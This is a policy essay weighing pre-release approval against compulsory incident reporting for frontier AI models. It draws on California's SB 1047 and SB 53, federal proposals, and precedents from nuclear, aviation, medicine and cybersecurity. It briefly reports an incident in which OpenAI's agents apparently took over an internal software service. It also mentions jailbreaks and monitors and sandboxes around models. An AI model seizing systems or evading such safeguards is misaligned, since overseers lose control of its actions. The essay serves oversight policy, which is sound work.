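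Reporting rules, including SB 53's computing threshold, also become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, in about four and a half years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a tenth of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model. Reporting still has an advantage over approval, because a regulator can ask for reports of deaths or damage without knowing what will cause them, whereas an examiner must know which dangers to test for.

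Waiting for approval delays the benefits of a model for everyone who would use it well, including defenders such as Mozilla's engineers, while reporting after release lets them start at once. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company bears a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs. This slightly understates the cost, because the company has to pay for monitoring whether or not anything happens.

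An official would also need grounds for refusing to approve a model. Bommasani and colleagues describe experts who read the same partial evidence and disagree about whether the worst risks are decades or months away. They recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. That standard is sensible but hard to meet, because an agency would have to show how much easier the model makes a biological attack, and few studies measure that for any current model.

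Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. If the tests are too weak to justify a refusal, they are also too weak to show that a release is safe. Under an approval regime, the developer could not sell the model until it had convinced the authority, whereas a reporting regime exposes the public to the risk while evidence accumulates. The choice depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether anyone could reverse it, because weak tests alone do not justify either regime.

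### How California chose reports

California never came close to requiring approval before release, although people sometimes treat its history as a choice between approval and reporting. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, would have let developers decide whether to release a model, subject to a legal standard that a court could enforce.

The bill applied mainly to models trained using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to record its tests in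 enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have banned the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

No official would have had to approve the release, and the developer's first compliance statement would have been due within 30 days afterwards. But the Attorney General could have sought an injunction or, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

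SB 1047 also contained a much broader reporting duty than the one California eventually adopted. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The covered events were theft of the model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He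 did not object to incident reporting in the message, though the veto blocked that requirement too. His objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop an approach. They led the work on the California report, which came out in June 2025 and takes no position on any particular bill. It starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared.

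Bommasani and colleagues proposed reducing the dilemma by producing more evidence. They favoured more disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events, an approach they called "trust but verify". They did not argue for waiting until something goes wrong, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

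They suggested that the state could encourage testing by exempting a developer from compulsory incident reports if it had tested its model sufficiently and published a summary. This fits poorly with their other suggestions. The weakness of tests, which they describe themselves, is the best reason to want reports about models that passed, and an exemption would remove that check where a test might have missed something.

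#### What happened to the reporting duty in SB 53

SB 53 was meant to carry out the experts' recommendations. As of July 2025, the bill relied on transparency and prescribed no particular safety standard, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee wanted to add mandatory outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not require them.

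The draft would have required many more incident reports than the law does:

| Event | Draft of July 2025 | Law as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Cyberattack that counts towards catastrophic risk | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |

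Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, if copying private code counts as damage to property rights. The weakness that became obvious in 2026 therefore came from changes to the definitions between July and September 2025, not from choosing reports over approval. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms to avoid overwhelming officials with reports, but they also wanted the state to review the criteria often and widen them where necessary.

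#### Later judgements on California's choice

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step and a way to generate evidence for later policy. They think California still needs better evaluation and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect many governments to want assurance that a model has undergone proper safety tests before they allow its deployment. Their support is not independent of the California report, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports and Cuéllar worked on both.

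The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves of SB 53 because the law avoids "rigid technical requirements or pre-deployment approvals". It thinks rules should respond to demonstrated risks. But it worries that companies will file reports as a formality, and that legislators will then turn to stricter regulation. SB 53 began badly by this standard, because the best-known AI incident of its first year did not meet its criteria for a report.

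### The case for approval

Some harms cannot be corrected after they happen. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that spreads between people, the developer can close the account and the agency can warn other companies, but neither can undo the release. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

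A reporting regime that waits for harm also cannot act until someone has been harmed. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article by a university student, makes this point by contrasting an oil spill, which everyone can see, with an AI catastrophe, which might not be apparent until it is too late. The student proposes a power to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. This is different from a licence, and it would still depend on somebody noticing the crisis.

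Defenders of reporting can answer that a good regime collects reports of near misses, so people can learn from them before anyone is harmed. This answer works for Ortega's proposal, under which a failed attack can be reportable, but not for the three American state laws, which mostly require harm before an incident is reportable. It also works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a biological attack may happen without any earlier near miss.

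Approval also has an advantage in timing. Before release, a developer that wants to sell its model has a strong incentive to answer the authority's questions. After release, customers depend on the product, investors expect revenue, and withdrawing the model would mean admitting a mistake. An agency that only had the right to receive reports would therefore be asking for the developer's help when the developer has the most to lose by giving it.

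### Who wants compulsory testing now?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws across the digital economy. Some officials in the Trump administration then pressed for a process like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the FDA model "suboptimal, because AI models are not drugs".

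Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, draws the opposite lesson from medicine. Drug companies have to run clinical trials under a public agency's rules, while AI companies largely judge their own products. She thinks a government review that cannot affect a release is not real oversight, and she objects to letting the companies under review help design it. But her evidence also shows why independent approval would be hard to organise. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. An agency would need some of the same people to investigate incidents after release, but it could concentrate them on the few cases that mattered.

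The government has since been inconsistent. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper notes that the order expressly bars anyone from reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. But that same month, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. The group calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

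That episode weakens the argument that a country can avoid the drawbacks of an approval system by not legislating for one. Officials who are alarmed enough may improvise a veto, leaving the developer with no published standard to meet, no deadline and no clear way to appeal.

Several proposals in Washington would make testing or auditing compulsory without requiring government permission for every release. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside verification of the most powerful models. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* supports compulsory audits by certified independent groups, with criminal and civil penalties for serious breaches.

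In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter of the Obernolte–Trahan draft explains how the draft could be used to stop a release. Licensed private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. If a verifier judged a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The release would go ahead unless the government persuaded the judge. The supporter concedes that the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and hopes that competing verifiers will develop them.

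OpenAI proposed a weaker requirement in its June 2026 blueprint. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), evaluation by CAISI would be compulsory before release, but it could not block the release, and the requirement would lapse at a deadline. CAISI would learn about each model before the public could use it, which would help it interpret later incident reports. But if it found something alarming, it could only ask the company to delay the release.

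By October, the federal government had turned its attention to incidents. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the reporting process.

### What each policy might cost

The choice depends on the size of the possible loss, as an invented example can show. Suppose that one release in every 100 is dangerous and will cause a $10 billion disaster unless somebody prevents it. An approval process catches 60% of dangerous releases but delays every release, at a cost of $200 million each. A reporting regime causes no delays and doesn't catch dangerous releases in advance, but a quick response averts 70% of the loss.

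The expected cost per release is the cost of delay plus the chance of a disaster times the loss that remains:

- Approval: $200 million + 0.01 × 0.4 × $10 billion = $240 million
- Reporting: 0.01 × 0.3 × $10 billion = $30 million

Reporting is eight times cheaper. In fact, approval costs more than doing nothing, which has an expected cost of $100 million.

Now suppose that the disaster would cost $1 trillion and would happen so fast that reporting averts only 5% of it:

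- Approval: $200 million + 0.01 × 0.4 × $1 trillion = $4.2 billion
- Reporting: 0.01 × 0.95 × $1 trillion = $9.5 billion

Approval now costs less than half as much as reporting. A country could also require both. If reporting prevents the same share of the loss from whatever approval misses, the four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | $10 billion loss, reporting averts 70% | $1 trillion loss, reporting averts 5% |
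| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Approval | $240 million | $4.2 billion |
| Reporting | $30 million | $9.5 billion |
| Both | $212 million | $4.0 billion |

Size alone does not decide the matter. Call the chance of a dangerous release *p*, the loss *L*, the cost of delay *D*, the share of dangerous releases that approval catches *a*, and the share of the loss that reporting averts *r*. Approval is cheaper than reporting only when

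*p* × (*a* − *r*) × *L* > *D*

If reporting prevents a larger share of the loss than approval does, approval is never cheaper, however large the loss. For a $1 trillion loss, with the other figures unchanged, reporting would have to prevent at least 58% of it to be as cheap as approval. If reporting prevents only 5%, approval is cheaper for any loss above about $36 billion.

The result also depends less than one might expect on how likely a release is to be dangerous. In the $1 trillion case, approval remains cheaper unless fewer than about one release in 2,750 is dangerous. Nobody knows the true rate, and someone who believes catastrophic releases are far rarer than that could reasonably prefer reporting even for the worst harms.

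The example leaves out the cost of reporting, although developers must pay for monitoring and the government for staff. It also assumes that approval never permanently blocks a safe model, and that a developer whose dangerous model is caught always complies and loses nothing by doing so. Nor does it include the effects of learning and deterrence. A report about one release can help other developers avoid the same flaw, and examiners can turn it into a test for the next model. The prospect of an examination may also persuade developers to build safer models, which would lower *p*.

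Average costs also don't show how severe the worst outcome could be. A government may accept a guaranteed loss of $200 million to avoid a small chance of losing $1 trillion, even if the expected costs are equal, because a country can absorb the smaller loss but might never recover from the larger one. Dollar figures are also a poor measure of the harm a pandemic causes.

### How medicine combines the two

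Most countries use both approval and reporting for medicines. In the United States, a company must show the FDA through clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Once the drug is on sale, the agency collects reports of side effects and can require new warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal.

Even a well-run trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug has a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in the trial. The chance that none of them has the side effect is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect. A trial large enough to detect it reliably would take far longer and expose many more volunteers to the drug.

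*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked 222 new medicines for a median of nearly 12 years after approval. The FDA took at least one significant safety action on 71 of them, or 32%. The actions were 61 new warnings of the most serious kind, 59 public safety notices and only three withdrawals.

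So surveillance found many safety problems that approval had missed, even though the drug trials were far more rigorous than today's tests of AI models. The study doesn't count the dangerous drugs that never reached patients, so it doesn't show that approval achieved little. Withdrawals were rare, so surveillance mostly changed how doctors used drugs that stayed on sale.

Drugs and AI models differ most in how they cause harm. Side effects usually harm patients one at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern while most users are still unharmed. A model that can help build a biological weapon may cause no harm for years and then contribute to a single catastrophe. Attackers also search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't look for a drug's most dangerous dose. A drug's formula stays the same after its trial, but a developer may replace a model within months,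 so examiners would always be behind.

These differences are reasons not to copy the FDA's procedure, but a government could still divide the work between approval and reports as the FDA does. It could require approval only where a failure would be irreversible, for example when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that may help novices make biological weapons. It could rely on reports for most cyber misuse, where developers can close accounts and victims can repair their systems. Officials could judge both approval requests and incident reports against Ortega's national security case, which the developer writes before release.

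Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved close to its legal deadline more often had safety problems after approval than other drugs did. This does not prove that haste caused the problems, since difficult cases may take longer to decide. But an AI model review that ends on a fixed date, as in OpenAI's blueprint, would put examiners under the same time pressure, and the models hardest to evaluate would be the most likely to be released before examiners had finished checking them.

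## What has compulsory reporting achieved in other industries?

Compulsory reporting usually gets regulators more information than voluntary reporting does, but few studies have measured how much harm it prevents. The best estimates come from laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, which seem to have reduced identity theft by about 6% to 13%. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have written important safety rules in response to accidents. But they also license, inspect and investigate, so nobody can say how much of the safety in those industries comes from reporting.

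Ortega took nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms as his models. Automated vehicles, medicine and cybersecurity offer further evidence, some of it less favorable to compulsory reporting.

| Field | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Plant operators | Accidents, and many faults in safety systems | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
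| Aviation | Aircraft operators | Accidents and certain malfunctions | Immediately |
| Genetic engineering | Laboratories | Escape of an organism from containment | 24 hours |
| Automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | One day for driverless systems, under the 2021 order |
| Critical infrastructure | The organisation attacked | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments |

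### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, requires plant operators to report a list of events. Many involve specific safety equipment, such as the systems that shut down the reactor or cool its core in an emergency. Operators must report when these systems switch on. They must also report events that could have disabled the backup system for removing leftover heat, even if that system kept working and was not needed. After the first notice, operators must keep the NRC informed about whether their protective measures are working.

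Ortega gives an example from the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 2024 its operator reported that the secondary containment, a barrier that helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign that a meltdown was coming. Under Wei and Heim's definitions, this was a hazard and not even a near miss. The regulator learned from the report that one layer of protection had failed while the others still worked.

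The NRC has changed its rules after serious accidents. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led it to start a research programme on fire safety, and in 1980 it issued new fire protection rules for plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it stationed at least two of its staff at every plant, so it no longer had to rely on what operators chose to tell it.

Neither change is good evidence for a duty to report, because the government would have heard about a major fire or a meltdown anyway. It needed the power to investigate the cause and to make every plant apply the lesson. The Millstone report better illustrates what the duty adds, because no outsider would have noticed that the barrier was not working.

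### Aviation

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The first notice covers basic facts such as the aircraft's position, the weather and the damage. Operators must also report some events even if nobody is hurt, including fires in flight and engine failures that throw debris out anywhere other than the exhaust. The board's investigators can visit the site, read maintenance records and interview staff. The board cannot make rules, so it recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to impose them.

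A good accident investigation doesn't guarantee that the resulting rule will address the cause. In 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. According to Ortega, the FAA responded in 2013 by raising the minimum flying time for airline co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500. But both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the new minimum would not have stopped either of them from flying.

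The compulsory system works alongside a voluntary one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report hazards and mistakes. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish them. Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million reports by 2023, or about 42,000 a year, and some of the information was unavailable from any other source. Compulsory reporting suits events that an airline can hardly hide, such as a crash, while voluntary reporting suits mistakes that often only the pilot knows about, such as misreading an instrument.

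Voluntary reporting can also be nearly complete. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, under a mostly voluntary system. However, nobody is blamed for a bird strike, and the collision often leaves evidence on the aircraft.

Railways tried to copy NASA's aviation reporting system and largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. NASA ran both programmes, so its involvement alone cannot explain why the aviation system succeeded. Wei and Heim attribute that success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry from the start. They doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and guard technical information, would be as willing to take part as the aviation industry was.

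### Laboratories handling dangerous organisms

Under one US programme, laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment. A spill can require a report even if nobody came close to falling ill. The laboratory must describe what happened, with a timeline, in enough detail for officials to understand the consequences.

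The Federal Select Agent Program oversees work with especially dangerous organisms and toxins, such as anthrax. Program inspectors can enter a registered laboratory without warning and read its records.

A prominent laboratory incident in 2015 was followed by a rule change, though Ortega gives no example of this kind. A private laboratory in Maryland found that a supposedly dead anthrax sample from the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground was alive. Investigators then found that Dugway had been shipping live anthrax by mistake for more than a decade. In 2017 the government tightened the select agent rules, requiring laboratories to show that their methods for killing such organisms work.

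Dugway could not report an error it had not noticed, however strict its duty to report. A customer discovered the error by testing what it had received. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an outside company or researcher who finds that a safeguard does not work as its developer believes.

### Automated vehicles

Automated vehicles may be the closest precedent for AI models, because the United States relies on incident reports and does not require federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards. Some states do require permits, as California does for driverless cars.

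In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares crash counts from before and after the order. From 2016 to 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. From July 2021 to May 2023, it recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation, or about 23 a month.

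Some of that increase surely came from the order, but the comparison exaggerates the order's effect. An agency investigates only some of the crashes it knows about, so the first figure leaves out crashes that the second would include. There were also more such cars on the road by 2023. The figures measure how much the agency knew rather than how safe the cars were.

#### How Cruise's incomplete report came out

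On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

The car's cameras had recorded the whole incident. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the video Cruise initially showed the department ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, which officials learned about from another government agency. Cruise said it had tried to show them the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars.

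In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case, admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

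The agencies exposed a misleading report within weeks, but they had advantages that an AI regulator might lack. The crash happened on a public street and injured someone, and the agencies could compare the company's account with a video. The heaviest sanction was the loss of a permit, which a regime without licences cannot impose. The fines totalled $2 million, within the range that California, New York and Illinois have set for AI developers that fail to report.

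### Hospitals and medical devices

In New York, a compulsory system for reporting medical harm has received far more reports than a voluntary one. The state requires hospitals to report certain harmful events, and its system received 11,028 reports between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York.

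Dixon and Frase use this gap to argue that voluntary systems miss valuable data. They are probably right, but the two systems covered different ranges of events. The Joint Commission sought reports only of events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. If both counts covered the same kinds of event, the ratio would almost certainly be well below 63 to 1.

They also credit New York's data with making care safer. In 2001 the state used it to write new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such errors then fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. This is weak evidence because the numbers are so small. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time.

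A legal duty to report harm does not help if staff fail to recognise or record it, because a hospital cannot tell the state about events it has no record of. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, compared hospitals' internal reports with a review of Medicare patients' medical records. The internal reports had captured only about 14% of the harm, often because staff did not think an event was reportable. The inspector general's 2025 follow-up found that hospitals still missed about half.

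In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. At the time, manufacturers had to report problems but hospitals did not. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. Manufacturers still submit about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database, according to one estimate that Wei and Heim cite.

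AI reaches users through a similar chain. A hospital or bank may use a model through a product that another company sells, and the model's developer may never hear about a failure. A law that binds only developers would have the same gap that device reporting had before 1990.

### Cybersecurity

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers 16 sectors including energy, transport and finance. It requires organisations to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

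The duty depends on a rule that defines who must report and which incidents count as substantial. CISA published a draft in April 2024. In 2025, more than three years after Congress passed the law, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues still described the final rule as forthcoming. An AI statute that left its definitions to an agency could face the same delay, and developers might release and replace several generations of models in the meantime.

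CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the victim, which would rarely know whether the attacker had used an AI model. It therefore complements an AI reporting law rather than replacing one.

Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. Banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator, and credit unions have 72. Federal agencies have one hour to notify CISA, which is realistic only because the guidelines moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process. Ortega's 24-hour notice likewise leaves the investigation for later.

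#### Did breach-notification laws reduce identity theft?

Cybersecurity has the best evidence on whether a duty to report prevents harm. American states adopted laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. The states did so at different times, so researchers could compare those that already had a law with those that did not.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. The study used consumers' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because breach notices could prompt some victims to report thefts they would not otherwise have reported.

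Wei and Heim cite later estimates by Kesari (2023) that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when states also required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Some states had exempted stolen encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

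Comparisons between states are imperfect because a state that tightens its law may also be taking other measures against fraud. But these studies provide much stronger evidence than a count of reports before and after a rule. Kesari's work also suggests that careful drafting matters about as much as having the duty at all.

It is less clear that the effect would carry over to AI. A breach notice goes to a customer, who can cancel a card or freeze an account. Under the state AI laws, companies send confidential reports to officials, and the potential victims of an attack hear nothing unless an official warns them. The duty to notify an attorney general is a closer parallel. Wei and Heim suggest it may work by deterring companies from unsafe practices, and an AI law with substantial penalties could do that too.

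No one could run a similar study on catastrophes. To distinguish a 10% reduction from chance, a researcher would need roughly 750 events before the law and nearly as many after it, and mass-casualty attacks, unlike identity theft, are far too rare for that. To tell whether an AI reporting law is working, a government will have to look at near misses or at how quickly developers fix the weaknesses they report.

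### Which features go with success?

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions, which also help show how Ortega's proposal differs from NASA's aviation system.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation system | Ortega's proposal |
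| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties or governments, usually to an agency | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers to a government agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Threats to national security |
| How close to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Includes hazards and near misses | Any event that weakens a safety claim |
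| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names | The agency knows the developer |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, investigation or regulatory action | Publication without names | Investigation and compulsory changes |

The framework is useful partly because proposals for AI reporting systems often omit some of its seven dimensions. Of the 30 articles that Wei and Heim reviewed, only three covered all seven, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory.

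Ortega's proposal is unusual because it makes one agency responsible for both learning from incidents and enforcing accountability. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely pursue both goals, because people who fear punishment tell an agency less. Aviation avoids this problem by giving the two jobs to separate bodies.

Requiring reports of near misses, as he does, is also uncommon. Most compulsory systems cover serious harm and leave near misses to voluntary reporting. The main exception is nuclear power, which supports his choice. There is a lot to learn from near misses, since in one hospital study 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm and less than 1% had caused major harm.

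Clear reporting triggers seem to matter in every field. When NHTSA's rules on disclosing safety defects were vague, car manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same faults NHTSA had identified. This is a reason for AI reporting rules to list specific events alongside a general standard such as "weakens a claim".

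Gailmard and colleagues, who studied reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, recommend a narrow start, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended for California. Reporting would be mandatory only for a few severe, well-defined events and voluntary for the rest, and the mandatory list would grow with experience. The FDA took this approach with its Sentinel system for monitoring drugs. California has amended its data-breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

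California's AI law has so far followed only the first half of this advice. Its list is very narrow, which is a sensible start only if somebody has the power and the obligation to widen it. The annual review that the law requires does not cover the list.

There are two reasons to be careful with lessons from the nine industries. First, Wei and Heim looked for practices that are common or praised in the literature, and did not measure which designs reduced harm. Second, they chose industries whose systems are public and well documented. They considered biosecurity, defence and weapons but left them out, along with the car industry. The excluded industries include the fields most like a national security regime, where much of the reporting is secret.

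### Does Ortega's analogy hold?

Ortega's analogy depends on worst cases that could kill thousands of people, and even by that standard aviation is an awkward example. The deadliest accident he mentions, a collision between two aircraft at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. He reaches thousands of deaths only by counting the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A bigger difficulty is that two equally dangerous industries can need different reporting rules. The severity of the worst case determines how much effort a government should put into prevention, but whether reports will help depends on other things, such as whether experts can say in advance which faults to watch for and whether a lesson from one failure applies to the next.

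Ortega's three model industries also impose checks before operation, which his proposal mostly leaves out. A reactor needs a licence, the FAA certifies aircraft and pilots, and laboratories must register before they handle select agents. Reporting then catches what those checks missed, so the record of these industries provides little evidence of how well reporting would work as the main safeguard. Automated vehicles and data breaches, which Ortega doesn't use, are better precedents for relying mainly on reporting.

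#### No fixed list of components

The NRC can write a precise list of reportable faults because every plant has a cooling system and a containment building. A language model has no equivalent parts. Its abilities are spread across billions of parameters, so a regulator cannot require a report when, for example, a virology component fails.

But the safeguards around a model do have parts: classifiers that screen requests, monitors that read the model's output, a sandbox for tests, and controls on who can reach the weights. A law could require developers to report whenever one of these was out of service or failed to contain a model, as the NRC required a report on the barrier at Millstone. Such a rule would probably have covered the incident OpenAI discovered in early July 2026, in which its agents had taken over an internal software service.

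The parallel with nuclear plants is imperfect for classifiers, which always let some harmful requests through. A plant operator can say whether a containment building is sealed, but for classifiers the law would need numerical limits like those in the standard for self-driving vehicles.

#### Few settled failure modes

The NTSB can list engine debris as a reportable event because engineers know what it may lead to. AI researchers have less knowledge of this kind, and Wei and Heim find no agreed way to classify or investigate AI incidents. An AI agency might receive a prompt and accurate report and still not find the cause of the incident.

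This is a reason to expect slower results, but reports are still useful. The NRC also lacked adequate fire rules before the Browns Ferry fire, and it needed five years to write them. In a young field, reports mostly help investigators discover which failures recur. Gailmard and colleagues make a similar argument for AI, where regulators know too little about how systems are used in practice to say which risks need a rule.

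#### Rapid turnover of models

Slow rule-making is a more serious problem. The fire rules took five years and the new requirements for co-pilots took four. If a developer replaces its leading model every six months, it will have replaced it eight times by the time a four-year rule-making process ends.

Regulators can move faster when the remedy is obvious. The FAA set new standards for cockpit doors in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. Some lessons learned from one AI model also still apply after that model is replaced, because developers reuse classifiers, test environments and ways of granting access. An agency would do best to concentrate on these lessons, and to send developers a warning within days while it works on a permanent rule.

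#### Users who try to cause harm

A report about AI misuse loses value more quickly than a report about a mechanical fault, because attackers start searching for another jailbreak after a developer blocks one. A mechanical fault stays fixed once the airline replaces the faulty part.

A fix can have unexpected effects when people act deliberately. The FAA required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings used such a door to lock his captain out, then crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

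Adversaries also limit what an agency can safely share. An airline that learns about a cracked turbine blade can tell every other airline, but a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers as well as developers. Wei and Heim note this difference between safety and security, writing that sharing information about hazards is essential to learning, while sharing information about security flaws carries risks. An AI incident can easily involve both a hazard and a security flaw.

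On this point cybersecurity is a better model than any of Ortega's three industries, because its defenders already deal with intelligent opponents and software that changes every week. They commonly tell the maker of a flawed product first and publish the details after it has had time to prepare a fix. An AI agency could borrow that practice, though a developer may not be able to fix a model as completely as a software company can patch a program. Wei and Heim point out that a model's failures are probabilistic, so a fix may make a harmful answer rarer without ruling it out.

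## Should reporting be compulsory?

A legal duty to report is most useful for serious incidents that would embarrass the company, because the company has the most reason to hide those. It is less useful for near misses. Outsiders rarely learn of them, so the threat of a penalty has little effect and reporting depends on the company's willingness. A good law would therefore protect people and companies that report as well as punish those that don't. The fines in the American state laws are far too small to change a purely financial decision.

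### What companies already share

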